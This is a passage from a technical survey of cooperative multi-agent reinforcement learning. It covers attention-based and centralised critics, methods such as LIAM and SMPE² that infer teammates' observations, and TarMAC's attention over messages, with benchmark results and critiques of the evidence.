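In Rover-Tower, the learned weights and MADDPG did well, the uniform weights did poorly, and DDPG failed completely. In Treasure Collection, the uniform weights were competitive with the learned ones and even DDPG did well, while MADDPG and COMA did poorly. In Cooperative Navigation, the average reward was −1.74 with learned weights and −1.76 with uniform weights (both ±0.05), compared with −1.89 for COMA and −2.09 for MADDPG, both in versions built on soft actor-critic.

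Iqbal and Sha attribute the pattern to the reward structure. When agents share rewards, a critic does not need to single out one teammate, and in these tasks each agent's own observation already allows a decent prediction. In Rover-Tower, by contrast, a rover's reward depends on what one particular tower observes. Level-based foraging and the warehouse use one team reward, so they lack the reward structure that gave learned weights their strongest result.

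In Treasure Collection, MAAC's advantage over MADDPG with soft actor-critic grew from 17 per cent with four agents to 98 per cent with eight and 208 per cent with twelve. Iqbal and Sha attribute this to MAAC's ability to select teammates and compress their information into a fixed-length list. This test did not include uniform weights, which compress the information just as much. Since uniform weights matched learned ones with eight agents, compression probably explains most of the gain. In Rover-Tower, MAAC's reward per episode held steady as the team grew, while MADDPG's did not.

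When Iqbal and Sha plotted the attention weights for one rover in Rover-Tower, most of the weight was on that rover's paired tower, and the weights on other rovers were near zero.

Later work has modified the attention critic. *Graph-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Topology* (2026) uses one for robots that each contribute 44 numbers, 36 of them from a laser scanner. It joins two robots' encodings and computes their attention score with one learned list of numbers instead of a query and a key. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies* (2025) puts attention in the actor as well. Its actors need every agent's observation to choose an action, so the filter is also used after training.

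### Choosing the critic's inputs by hand

A designer can also decide what the critic receives. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, tested this with MAPPO in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of battles in which each agent controls one unit and sees only what is near it. They compared four inputs:

- the observations of all agents, joined together;
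- the global state that the game provides, which describes all units but leaves out details such as which actions an agent can take at that moment;
- an agent-specific state, which adds the agent's own observation to the global state;
- a pruned agent-specific state, which leaves out features that the other two parts both contain.

The joined observations worked badly, especially in large teams. The global state did better but fell short on the harder maps, probably because it lacks details specific to each agent. Both agent-specific versions did well, and pruning helped on only a few maps. The table gives median win rates in per cent over six runs on four of the harder maps. It includes IPPO for comparison, whose critic takes only the agent's own observation as input.

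| Map | Agents | Pruned state | Unpruned state | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 | 89.1 | 88.3 | 87.5 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 8 | 84.4 | 63.3 | 82.8 |
| MMM2 | 10 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 86.7 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 | 93.8 | 85.9 | 69.5 |

IPPO came within four points of MAPPO with the pruned state on every one of the 23 maps except the one with 27 agents. The 21-point gap between the two MAPPO versions on 3s5z_vs_3s6z is hard to interpret because their win rates there had standard deviations of 34 and 19 points.

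The evidence for a centralised critic was clearer in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Yu and colleagues gave the critic the player's observation plus the player's own cards, which the player most needs to infer. With two players, MAPPO averaged 23.89 and IPPO 24.00, but with five, MAPPO averaged 23.04 and IPPO 20.75. This critic needed no filter because Yu and colleagues had added only relevant information.

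Removing inputs also helped in SMAC when a unit had died. The global state still describes the rest of the battle, but the dead agent's own features are zero, and this combination is rare in the critic's training data. Yu and colleagues replaced the critic's input for a dead agent with zeros and that agent's identity number, and win rates rose.

Designers can also filter by a fixed rule. *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic* (2026) gives each critic the observations and actions of only the $K$ nearest agents, so its input doesn't grow with the team. This suits tasks in which nearby agents matter most, but in Rover-Tower it could leave out the one tower a rover depends on, because rovers and towers are paired at random.

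### Why a better-informed critic need not give better policies

Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, asked what a centralised critic does for actors that see only their own histories. They assume that each critic has already learned the correct values. A local critic's value is then the average of the centralised critic's values over everything the teammates may have seen and done:

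$$Q_i(h_i,a_i)=\mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mathbf h,\mathbf a)\mid h_i,a_i\big],$$

where $\mathbf h$ and $\mathbf a$ are the histories and actions of the whole team. An actor's update is the critic's value times $\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)$, the change in the actor's parameters that makes the chosen action more likely. That second factor depends only on the agent's own history and action. The local critic therefore does the averaging in advance, and with the centralised critic the averaging happens over many updates. The expected update is the same.

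Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with the Climb Game, in which two agents each choose one of three actions and share the payoff. The last column is agent 1's average payoff when agent 2 chooses at random.

| Agent 1's action | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 | Agent 2 plays 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| 2 | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.7 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.7 |

The highest payoff is 11, but action 3 has the highest average payoff for each agent. A centralised critic learns all nine payoffs, including the 11, but each actor's updates still average over the other agent's choices. In 50 runs per method, the agents settled on action 3 and a payoff of 5 with either critic. A single controller that chose both actions always found the payoff of 11.

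The second result concerns variance, meaning how much the updates scatter around their average. Up to a constant factor, a centralised critic adds

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\operatorname{Var}\big(Q(\mathbf h,\mathbf a)\mid h_i,a_i\big)\,\big\lVert\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)\big\rVert^2\Big],$$

which is never negative. In another of their games, one agent picks cereal or pickles and the other picks milk or vodka. Cereal with milk pays 3, pickles with vodka pays 1, and the other pairs pay 0. If the second agent picks at random, a local critic values cereal at 1.5 every time. A centralised critic values it at 3 or 0, depending on the drink.

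This result differs from the food example, in which giving the critic the food's side reduced the noise in B's updates, because training uses the critic differently in the two cases. In the food example, training subtracted the critic's estimate from the reward the team had received, which already varied with the food's side. The theorem covers updates that use the critic's value in place of the reward. In those updates, a local critic averages out the variation from teammates, whereas a centralised critic adds it back. MAAC uses its critic's value directly, while MAPPO relies mostly on received rewards, so the variance result applies more directly to MAAC.

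Information that does not affect the return does not change a correct critic's value, so blocking it changes neither the expected update nor its variance. Blocking information that does affect the return lowers the variance, because the critic becomes more like a local one, but by the same averaging argument it does not change the expected update. In theory, then, attention weights in the critic cannot steer the actors towards better coordination. They can help the critic learn its values faster or more accurately, but the theorems do not cover this because they assume correct critics.

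### Learning the critic in practice

That gain can be real, because critics are hard to learn. A local critic has to average over teammates whose policies keep changing, while a centralised critic takes their actions as input and needs less correction when their policies change. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an earlier paper on the same theory, describes a trade-off in which a centralised critic gives less biased values but noisier policy updates, and suggests that neither critic will be better in every setting.

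In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, a critic based on one agent's history performed the same on most tasks as a centralised critic based on the whole team's histories. On a few tasks, the centralised critic did worse. In Capture Target, where agents must catch a moving target at the same moment, it fell behind when the grid grew from 6 × 6 to 12 × 12. In Dec-Tiger, where two agents must listen to find out which of two doors hides a tiger, the agents trained with the centralised critic gave up listening and opened an agreed door at once.

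Giving the critic the true state instead of the agents' histories shortens its input but can bias the updates. In Dec-Tiger, each round of listening gives a correct clue 85 per cent of the time. Under a policy that listens twice and then opens a door, a critic that receives only the tiger's position values listening at −18.2, whatever the agents have heard. But once both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, opening the right-hand door earns 19.9 on average. The critic's estimates cannot reflect the information the agents have gathered, because its input does not include their histories.

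Lyu and colleagues recommend giving the critic both the histories and the state. In theory this has the highest variance of the options they compare, but it adds no bias, and it usually did best on the more complicated tasks. MAPPO's agent-specific state follows the same principle. *Cross-Modal Navigation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also combines histories with the global state in its method, CRONA, and proves that this adds no bias.

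MAAC's critic encodes only current observations, which suits its actors because they have no memory. Most work on the warehouse uses actors with memory, and for these the encoder would need to take in histories too. Otherwise, it could introduce a bias like that of the state-only critic.

The bias of a state-only critic can sometimes help. In Move Box, two agents push a box together and earn 100 for reaching a far target or 10 for a near one. Agents trained with either history-based critic settled for the near target, while agents trained with the state-only critic reached the far one. Lyu and colleagues treat this as a special case in which the bias happened to push the agents out of a poor solution.

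### When centralised training helps

*Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) describes the consensus for purely cooperative benchmarks as "modest but reliable gains" from centralised training. The gains on SMAC were modest, but the failures in Dec-Tiger and Capture Target suggest that such gains are not reliable. Cardei and colleagues found no form of training that was best on every measure, and IPPO often performed strongly in their tests on the STAT environment.

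MAPPO's advantage over IPPO is larger in some tasks. *CoRe-MARL* (2026) trained agents to redistribute resources fairly across a network of centres. Over the last 100 of 30,000 episodes, MAPPO's average reward was −5.68 and IPPO's was −17.81. The underlying outcomes differed less, with MAPPO providing 16 per cent more service and a 14 per cent smaller service gap. MAPPO also had a larger lead in the warehouse with four robots, but that lead disappeared when Cardei and colleagues used default settings.

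Joint information seems to help most when the agents can also act on it jointly. In *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026) had two predators hunt two prey on small grids, using either independent Q-learning or central Q-learning, which keeps one table of values for the predators' 25 joint actions. With central learning, each predator still chose its own action, by averaging the table over its partner's possible actions, much as a centralised critic's values average out in an actor's updates. Central learning coordinated the predators no better than independent learning, and they took up to 18 steps longer to capture the prey.

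When both predators instead took the best joint action in the table, capture time on the 5 × 5 grid fell from 40.8 steps to 23.7, but only with fast prey and unlimited stamina. On the 8 × 8 grid, the same change made them 6 to 15 per cent slower. In 80 to 94 per cent of the situations it met there, the team had never tried the joint action rated best in its table, compared with 14 to 27 per cent on the smaller grid. One predator could catch a prey alone in this game, so tasks that require teamwork might give a different result.

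## Filters that decide what to infer about teammates

Teammates' observations influence an actor's choices more directly when the agent learns to predict them, because the actor then uses those predictions. A filter can select the parts of the observations that are worth predicting.

In the food example, B had no clue to the food's side. Suppose instead that B can watch A take one step before it has to move. A steps left if the food is on the left, so B's next observation reveals the side. A network that has learned to infer A's reading from A's movement then gives B's actor the food's side. An actor with a memory could also learn to follow A from rewards alone, so the network's guess doesn't raise the best possible return. It may speed up learning, because A's real reading can correct the guess at every training step, whereas rewards for loading food are rare.

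### Reconstructing everything a teammate observes

Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced LIAM, short for Local Information Agent Modelling. It trains a single agent to deal with others whose policies do not change. A recurrent network, the encoder, turns the agent's own observations and actions so far into a short list of numbers, $z_t$. A second network, the decoder, turns $z_t$ into a guess at the other agent's current observation and action. For agent $i$ and another agent $j$, both networks minimise

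$$\frac1H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big[\lVert \hat o_j^t-o_j^t\rVert^2-\log \hat p(a_j^t\mid z_t)\Big],\qquad z_t=f(o_i^{1:t},a_i^{1:t-1}),$$

where $H$ is the length of the episode, $\hat o_j^t$ is the guessed observation and $\hat p$ is the probability that the decoder gave to the action $j$ really took. The actor and critic receive $z_t$ next to the agent's own observation. After training, only the encoder and the actor remain. Rewards never train the encoder, because LIAM blocks the gradient from the actor and critic.

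In one test game, two agents must each reach the landmark of their own colour, but each can see only the other's colour. They can send each other messages. After about ten steps, LIAM's encoder identified its agent's own colour more than 90 per cent of the time by relating the messages the agent had sent to how its partner moved in response.

LIAM also played level-based foraging on a 20×20 grid with two agents and four food items. The trained agent saw four squares in each direction, and its teammate saw the whole grid. Papoudakis and colleagues compared LIAM with an agent that received the teammate's real observations and actions, even while acting, and with one that had only a recurrent memory. In all three games, LIAM's return was closer to that of the fully informed agent than to that of the memory-only agent. This is good evidence that guesses can replace part of what a teammate could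 have sent, though only for one learner with teammates that never change.

In the same paper, Papoudakis and colleagues describe two limits. If the other agent's actions do not affect what the learner observes, the encoder has no evidence to infer from and produces an average guess. The loss also weights every feature equally, which they expect to cause trouble with images, where most pixels are irrelevant.

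*SIDE* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2021) infers a substitute for the true state when that state is unavailable even in training. It builds the substitute from the memories of all agents' networks and feeds it to the network that combines the agents' values in QMIX. On the StarCraft map MMM2, SIDE won a median of 81 per cent of its battles, while QMIX won 61 per cent with the true state and 5 per cent with the agents' joined observations instead. On 5m_vs_6m, SIDE and QMIX with joined observations both won 73 per cent. SIDE uses the inferred state only in training, so its agents act without any guess about their teammates.

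### How SMPE² gates the prediction target

Kontogiannis and colleagues designed SMPE² (State Modelling for Policy Enhancement through Exploration) for teams in which every agent is learning. It adds a filter to LIAM's idea. They were motivated partly by a finding from MASIA, a communication method, that redundant state information can harm a policy. Each agent $i$ has its own set of networks, which work as follows.

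1. The encoder turns the agent's current observation $o_i$ into a normal distribution and draws a belief $z_i$ from it. The belief has 32 numbers in foraging and the warehouse.
2. The decoder turns $z_i$ into a guess $\hat o_j$ at each teammate's observation.
3. A gate network turns the teammate's real observation into one gate for each feature, $w_{ij}=\sigma(\phi_i(o_j))$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ keeps each gate between 0 and 1.
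4. The gates multiply both the real observation and the guess, and training compares the two products.
5. The actor chooses from its own history and the belief, $\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i,z_i)$.

The gate network needs the teammate's real observation, so it can run only in training. During execution, agents receive nothing from their teammates, and they keep the encoder but not the gate. The encoder's training focused on certain features.

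The comparison in step 4 is the reconstruction loss,

$$L_{\text{rec}}=\sum_{j\neq i}\lVert \tilde w_{ij}\odot o_j-w_{ij}\odot\hat o_j\rVert^2,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature and $\tilde w_{ij}$ comes from an older copy of the gate network, which keeps the target steady. When the copy is up to date, the loss for one feature is $w^2(o-\hat o)^2$, so the square of the gate sets how much an error counts. In the food example, suppose B's gate is 1 on the food's side and 0.1 on the nine other readings. The side's share of the loss then rises from 10 per cent to about 92 per cent, if the errors are of equal size.

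To tie the gates to the team's reward, SMPE² trains a second critic. Its input is the agent's own observation joined to the gated observations of its teammates, $\hat s=(o_i,\,w_{ij}\odot o_j \text{ for all } j)$, and it minimises

$$L^{w}_{\text{critic}}=\big[r+\gamma V_{k'}(\hat s')-V_k(\hat s)\big]^2,$$

where $\hat s'$ is the gated state at the next step and $V_{k'}$ is a delayed copy of the critic. Closing a gate on something that affects the return makes this critic less accurate, so its loss tends to open that gate again. The actor does not use the second critic. It learns from an ordinary critic that sees the whole state without gates, as in MAA2C, the algorithm on which Kontogiannis and colleagues built SMPE².

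Two smaller terms complete the loss. The norm term, $L_{\text{norm}}=-\lVert w_i\rVert^2$, where $w_i$ holds all of agent $i$'s gates, encourages gates to open. The KL term penalises the divergence of each agent's belief distribution from a standard normal distribution, which pulls all agents' beliefs towards the same distribution.

| Term | Networks it trains | Weight in foraging | Weight in the warehouse |
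|---|---|---|---|
| Second critic | gates, second critic | 1 | 1 |
| Reconstruction | encoder, decoder, gates | 0.5 | 1 |
| Norm | gates | 1 | 0.1 |
| KL | encoder | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The belief adds no information to the actor's input, because the encoder computes it from $o_i$, which the actor's history already contains, and adds random noise. Any benefit must come from presenting the same information in a form that is easier to learn from. The encoder also has no memory, so $z_i$ alone could not reproduce LIAM's result with the hidden colour, which depended on remembering earlier messages. Kontogiannis and colleagues report that recurrent encoders did not improve results in their experiments.

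### The order of training

Training repeats this cycle:

1. At every step, each agent draws a belief, acts on its history and belief, and receives the team's reward plus an exploration bonus. The program stores the step in a buffer that holds 50,000.
2. When a batch of ten parallel episodes ends, each agent updates its actor, then the ordinary critic, and then the second critic together with the gates.
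3. Every 2,000 steps, each agent draws 16 samples from the buffer. It updates the encoder on the reconstruction and KL terms, the decoder on the reconstruction term, and the gates on the reconstruction and norm terms.
4. Every 100,000 steps, the older copy of the gate network catches up with the current one.

Kontogiannis and colleagues criticise LIAM and similar methods because their representations have no connection to the policy. In SMPE² the connection is indirect. Neither the actor's loss nor either critic's loss updates the encoder. Instead, rewards change the second critic, which changes the gates, which in turn change which errors the encoder has to correct. The learning rates weaken this path further, because the second critic updates the gates with a learning rate that is a tenth of the reconstruction loss's in foraging and a hundredth in the warehouse.

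### Why the gates could all close

If every gate is 0 in both the current network and the older copy, both products in the reconstruction loss are 0. The loss is then 0 whatever the decoder predicts, so the encoder learns nothing about teammates.

The older copy prevents this from happening at once, because while $\tilde w$ stays at 0.5, a gate of 0 leaves an error of $(0.5\,o)^2$. But each time the copy is updated to match the current gate, it takes on any decline since the last update. Noise in the sampled belief could cause such a decline. If the belief is right on average but fluctuates, the gate that minimises the loss lies slightly below its copy, unless the decoder compensates. These small reductions can add up, because the copy is updated 100 times in 10 million steps.

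The norm term pushes the other way. Its gradient for one gate is $-2w$, so it raises the gate at each training step. The push fades as the gate closes, because both $w$ and the sigmoid's slope shrink toward 0. On the sigmoid's input, the push is $2w^2(1-w)$, which is 0.25 for a gate of 0.5 and about 0.005 for a gate of 0.05. The term is therefore better at keeping gates open than at reopening closed ones. It also treats all features alike, whether or not they are useful.

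Removing the norm term lowered the return in the ablations, and any weight between 0.1 and 1 performed about the same. These results are consistent with the argument about closed gates, but the paper does not show whether the gates closed in the runs without the term.

### What the reconstruction loss does to one gate

Kontogiannis and colleagues describe the gates as leaving only features that the belief can infer and that matter for the agent's rewards. They give no derivation of this. What they prove is that adding beliefs does not change the best achievable value, which holds for any gates at all. The gradient of the reconstruction loss for one gate is

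$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\big(\tilde w o-w\hat o\big)^2=-2\hat o\,(\tilde w o-w\hat o).$$

Training moves the gate against this gradient. The table shows the effect for a feature with a true value of 1 when the gate and its copy are both 0.5.

| Decoder's guess | Gradient | Effect on the gate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.75 | closes |
| 0 | 0 | none |
| 0.4 | −0.24 | opens |
| 1 | 0 | none |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | closes |

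A poor guess can thus open the gate, close it or leave it unchanged. The loss opens the gate if the guess is too small, which makes the product larger, and closes it if the guess is too large or has the wrong sign.

This matters most for features that the agent cannot infer, which the filter should block. For example, a reading might be 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the agent's own observation might give no clue to which. The decoder's best guess is then 0.5. If the gate is the same in both cases, the gradient opens it when the reading is 1 and closes it equally strongly when the reading is 0, so on average the gate does not move.

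However, the gate can differ between the two cases because the gate network takes the teammate's real reading as input. Suppose the gate is 1 when the reading is 1 and 0 when the reading is 0, and the decoder always guesses 1. The product of gate and guess then always matches the gated target, so the reconstruction loss is 0 even though the belief contains nothing about the reading.

With the warehouse weights, training would favour this arrangement, because its reconstruction and norm terms add up to −0.05 on average, compared with 0.15 for an open gate and a guess of 0.5. All but two of the 71 numbers in a warehouse robot's observation are yes-or-no readings of this kind. With the foraging weights, training would favour the open gate and the guess of 0.5, which total −0.875 compared with −0.5. Kontogiannis and colleagues show gate values only for foraging, so it is unknown whether trained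 gates behave this way. They do show that the reconstruction loss falls during training in foraging and in Spread, a game described below, and conclude that the beliefs can reconstruct informative features. The falling loss is weak evidence for that, because the gates have access to the correct values.

A low gate value also does not show that a feature is useless to the second critic. Training this critic encourages gates to stay open on useful features but puts little pressure on them to close on useless ones, which the critic can learn to ignore. The critic can also make up for a gate of 0.1 by giving that input ten times the weight.

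### The exploration bonus

The beliefs have a second use in SMPE². A hashing function, SimHash, sorts them into groups so that similar beliefs usually land in the same group. The program counts how often each group has come up, and agent $i$ receives the reward

$$\tilde r_i=r+\beta\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{n(z_i)}},$$

where $n(z_i)$ is the count for the group of its current belief. The fraction is 1 for a new group, 0.5 on the fourth visit and 0.1 on the hundredth.

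An agent that earns a bonus for unfamiliar beliefs also seeks out unfamiliar observations, which are hard for its teammates' decoders to predict. Kontogiannis and colleagues call this adversarial exploration, because each agent makes its teammates' prediction task harder and so, they argue, helps them form better beliefs. They base beliefs on the current observation rather than the whole history because, with a history-based belief, a valuable new observation at the end of a familiar route would earn only a small bonus.

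In foraging, $\beta$ is 0.1, so an agent that met a new group at each of the 50 steps of an episode would collect a bonus of 5, while clearing all the food earns 1. The bonus can therefore outweigh the task reward early in training. It shrinks as the counts grow, and the curves show it falling smoothly to a low level. In the warehouse, $\beta$ is 0.001, so the bonus over 500 steps cannot exceed 0.5, which is half the reward for a delivery.

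### Results in foraging and the warehouse

Kontogiannis and colleagues tested SMPE² on six cooperative foraging tasks for 10 million steps and on the three hard warehouse tasks for 40 million, with six runs per setting. They compared it with MAA2C, MAPPO, COMA and ATM, which gives agents an attention-based memory. They also compared it with three methods that encourage exploration. EOI rewards agents for behaving differently from one another, EMC rewards curiosity, and MASER sets subgoals.

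SMPE² fully solved 2s-9x9-3p-2f and 4s-11x11-3p-2f. Almost every algorithm in the 2025 benchmark scored zero on the second task, and in the SMPE² experiments all other methods stayed at zero on both 11x11 tasks. On the remaining foraging tasks, SMPE² learned faster or had a higher return during training. SMPE² also worked with MAPPO instead of MAA2C as its underlying algorithm, and this version almost solved the 9x9 task, on which plain MAPPO did poorly.

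SMPE² did better than every method in the comparison on all three warehouse tasks, but the comparison left out MAT-DEC and HAPPO, each of which had led the 2025 benchmark on one of these tasks. The SMPE² paper reports returns as learning curves, without a table of final scores, so they cannot be compared exactly with the benchmark's scores. The shaded bands around the curves cover the middle half of the six runs, so they can leave out the worst one or two, even though runs on such tasks can differ greatly.

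None of the compared methods lets agents communicate or see their teammates' observations while they act. The results show that SMPE² beats other teams whose agents act only on their own information, but not how much of the benefit of sharing information SMPE² recovers. LIAM's experiments included a fully informed reference agent to measure this. Such a reference would be particularly useful in foraging, where the gain from full sharing depends on the coordinates that agents receive.

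SMPE² is fairly cheap. The table gives the training times on 2s-12x12-2p-2f with the same computer.

| Method | Training time |
|---|---|
| MAA2C | 37 min |
| COMA | 54 min |
| SMPE² | 1 h 13 min |
| ATM | 2 h 32 min |
| EOI | 17 h 11 min |
| MASER | 25 h 8 min |
| EMC | 29 h 34 min |

By these figures, SMPE² was 14 times as fast as EOI, 21 times as fast as MASER and 24 times as fast as EMC. The paper's text gives larger factors of 17, 25 and 30. SMPE² took about twice as long as MAA2C with two agents, and the extra time grows with the size of the team because each agent has its own decoder, which predicts every teammate's observation. With four warehouse robots, each decoder predicts 213 numbers, for a total of 852. With eight robots, each predicts 497, for a total of 3,976.

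### Which parts of the method matter

The ablations removed one part at a time, and each removal lowered the return or slowed learning:

- Without the gates, agents reconstructed teammates' observations in full. Returns were lower and the runs were less likely to reach good policies.
- Without the second critic's loss, only the reconstruction and norm terms trained the gates. This also cost return and slowed learning.
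- With the second critic alone, which then had to train the actor as well, results varied widely, and some runs ended with very poor policies.
- Without the exploration bonus, the method failed completely on the sparse-reward tasks.
- With a bonus for new observations instead of new beliefs, the returns fell short of those of the full method.

Because the method fails without the bonus, much of its lead over MAA2C and MAPPO on the hardest foraging tasks may come from exploration. Good beliefs do not help a team that never loads food by chance. Beliefs and gates still matter on these tasks, since the versions without gates kept the bonus and did worse.

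The gates may have helped by giving the actor more useful beliefs or by grouping situations better for the bonus, which counts beliefs. Keeping the belief-based bonus but withholding the belief from the actor could separate these two effects, but the ablations do not include this test.

The clearest evidence that beliefs help comes from tasks where Kontogiannis and colleagues left out the bonus. In Spread, a team must cover as many landmarks as it has agents without colliding, and is rewarded at every step. SMPE² without the bonus did better than MAA2C, MAPPO, COMA and ATM with three, four, five and eight agents. It also did best in a game where one agent sees the goal and signals it to another. These tasks need much less exploration, so the gain must come from the beliefs and their training. The comparison does not measure how much the gates contributed.

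In Spread, lowering the weight of the reconstruction term slowed learning and made returns worse. Raising it made returns slightly worse and more variable, which Kontogiannis and colleagues attribute to the term crowding out policy learning.

They also compared SMPE² with SIDE and with MLIAM, their own extension of LIAM to teams in which all agents learn. SMPE² clearly beat both in Spread-type games and in foraging. They partly attribute this to MLIAM having to predict teammates' joint actions, whose number grows exponentially with team size, but the original LIAM's decoder grows only linearly with the number of agents. A simpler explanation for the foraging results is that MLIAM and SIDE lack an exploration bonus, and SMPE² itself fails on the hardest tasks without one.

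### What the beliefs and gates look like

Kontogiannis and colleagues examined the beliefs at the 45th step of foraging episodes with three agents. They reduced the beliefs to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method for mapping high-dimensional data, and trained a simple classifier to predict from a point on the map which agent held the belief.

| Version | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full SMPE² | 57.5% |
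| Without the gates | 80.8% |
| Without the KL term | 99.3% |

The paper's text reports 80.3 per cent accuracy for the version without gates, while random guessing would be right a third of the time. Kontogiannis and colleagues interpret low accuracy as a sign of cohesive beliefs, meaning that the agents describe the unseen state in similar ways.

The test does not show that the beliefs are correct. The KL term pulls every agent's beliefs towards the same distribution, so it lowers the classifier's accuracy whether or not the beliefs contain any information. Empty beliefs would give an accuracy of about 33 per cent, a better result on this test than the full method's. A direct test would measure how well one can predict a teammate's real position or the unseen food from $z_i$.

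The paper illustrates the gates with one state from the best policy SMPE² found in a foraging task with three agents and two food items. All three agents must load the item on the right together, and each sees four squares in every direction. Agents 1 and 2 see each other, and agent 3 is near the food on the right.

Agent 1's gates on agent 3's observation are high for agent 3's own position and for the food on the right, and low for the food on the left, which the team's plan ignores. On agent 2's observation, agent 1's gate is 0.05 for agent 2's x coordinate and 0.12 for the x coordinate of the food on the right. Kontogiannis and colleagues explain that the first gate is low because both agents stand in the same column, so agent 1 already knows the coordinate, and the second is low because agent 2 cannot see that food. Squaring the gates shows that errors in these features have 0.25 and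 1.4 per cent of the weight they would have with open gates. Agent 3's gates on agents 1 and 2 are nearly identical, as expected for two agents with the same level standing next to each other.

The picture is plausible but supports the paper's reading only weakly. Agent 1 sees neither agent 3 nor the food on the right, so it can infer little about where they are except that they are out of sight. Under the paper's definition of a non-informative feature, the gates on such features should tend to close, yet they are open. Agent 1's gates on agent 3 also depend only on agent 3's observation, not directly on what agent 1 knows. An open gate can therefore reflect what is generally useful in such a position, but it can reflect a gap in agent 1's current knowledge only if agent 3's observation happens to reveal that gap.

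The explanations could also fit almost any gate value. A gate may be low because the feature is irrelevant or easy to infer, and high because the feature is useful or was chosen, in the paper's words, "to facilitate the reconstruction training". Showing that the gates follow the intended rule would require predicting their values before looking at them and testing the predictions on many states.

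### Later work

Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Think How Your Teammates Think*, moved the filter to the time when the team acts, still without messages. In their method, AIM, agent $i$ reconstructs part of teammate $j$'s view by shifting the origin of its own observation to $j$'s position and keeping only what both can see. It also uses its own history to form beliefs about what each teammate will do, and it trains these beliefs by predicting the teammates' real actions.

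The agent then applies two filters to its guesses. The first scores how accurate each reconstructed view is likely to be and keeps the $k$ teammates with the highest scores. The second is an attention layer that weights these teammates by how well their reconstructed views match the agent's own history, then takes a weighted sum of the agent's beliefs about them. Unlike SMPE²'s gates, the agent can still use both filters after training, because they need only its own guesses.

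The accuracy score has a weak basis because neither of the two losses that train it compares a reconstructed view with what the teammate really saw. One loss makes agents $i$ and $j$ score each other alike, and the other gives each agent's view of itself the highest score. Wu and colleagues argue that networks give similar inputs similar scores, so views close to a real observation will score high.

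Wu and colleagues tested AIM on StarCraft, a football game and particle games such as Spread. Their baselines include two methods whose agents communicate, MAIC and T2MAC, a comparison that SMPE²'s tests lack. They report that AIM performs best or close to best in most scenarios. They did not test it on foraging or the warehouse, or compare it with SMPE².

Qiao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperating with Future Collaborators*, tested SMPE² on tasks in which some agents start before others. In their version of the warehouse, two robots first inspect candidate tasks, some of which are invalid, and leave their findings for two robots that act later. They kept SMPE²'s original networks and losses and trained it for 2 million steps, with five runs per setting. In the harder warehouse version, SMPE² completed 47 to 48 per cent of the tasks on several schedules, while MAPPO completed 63 to 69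 per cent. SMPE² also did worse than MAPPO on the particle games and the easier warehouse version.

These results are evidence against SMPE² as a general improvement over MAPPO, but weaker evidence against its original claims. In the later tests, SMPE² trained for two million steps, a twentieth of its training in the standard warehouse, and its encoders, gates and second critic all need time to learn. The robots there could also read their teammates' findings directly, so they had less to infer.

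## Attention over teammates' messages while the team acts

SMPE² and AIM give each actor a guess about its teammates. If the agents can send messages, the actor receives real information instead, and the best return the team can reach may rise, as it did when A told B where the food was. A filter's mistakes also do more harm here. A poor attention weight in the critic only makes training worse, but a weight near zero on A's message leaves B not knowing which side the food is on when it has to move.

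### How TarMAC matches messages to receivers

*TarMAC* (Das, Gervet and colleagues, 2018) applies to messages between actors the same query-and-key matching that MAAC uses in its critic. An earlier method, VAIN, also used attention between agents, but only to predict what would happen one step ahead, whereas TarMAC learns from the team's reward.

1. Each agent's recurrent network updates its memory from the agent's observation and the messages that have just arrived.
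2. From this memory the network produces an action and a message. The message has a signature of 16 numbers, which describes the agents it is meant for, and a value of 32 numbers, which holds the content.
3. At the next step, each receiver turns its own memory into a query of 16 numbers and compares it with every signature. The softmax function turns the matches into attention weights.
4. The receiver adds up the values by weight. For receiver $j$, the result is

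$$c_j^{t+1}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_{ji}\,v_i^{t},$$

where $v_i^t$ is the value that agent $i$ sent at step $t$ and $\alpha_{ji}$ is the weight that $j$ gives it. The sum runs over all $N$ agents, so it includes the receiver's own message.

In one test game, four agents look for squares of particular colours, and each sees only a small patch of the grid. When agent 2 passed a blue square, agent 4, which was looking for blue, began to give agent 2's messages a high weight, and later reached the square. Das and colleagues think the signature held the colour agent 2 saw and the value held its position.

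The agents learn which messages to attend to during training, without being told. The correction to a receiver's action passes back through the attention weights and values into the sender's network, so senders learn from how receivers used their messages.

With TarMAC's message sizes, a robot in a four-robot warehouse would receive 144 numbers from its teammates instead of 213, and its recurrent network would take in only 32 numbers after the weighting. In a larger team, the robot would receive more numbers, but its network would still take in 32. Every TarMAC message goes to every teammate, and the weights only determine how much of it each receiver uses, although *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) uses TarMAC as an example of targeted communication, in which agents choose whom to communicate with.

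Agents can also exchange messages twice before they act. After the first exchange, each agent combines the weighted sum with its memory and computes a new signature, value and query for the second.

### What the weights added to plain messages

The table gives success rates in per cent. In the traffic game, up to 20 cars cross four connected junctions, and each car sees only the squares next to it. In the last task, four agents must find the fireplace in a simulated 3D house. The column for averaged messages shows methods that weight every message equally.

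| Task | No messages | Averaged messages | TarMAC | TarMAC, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
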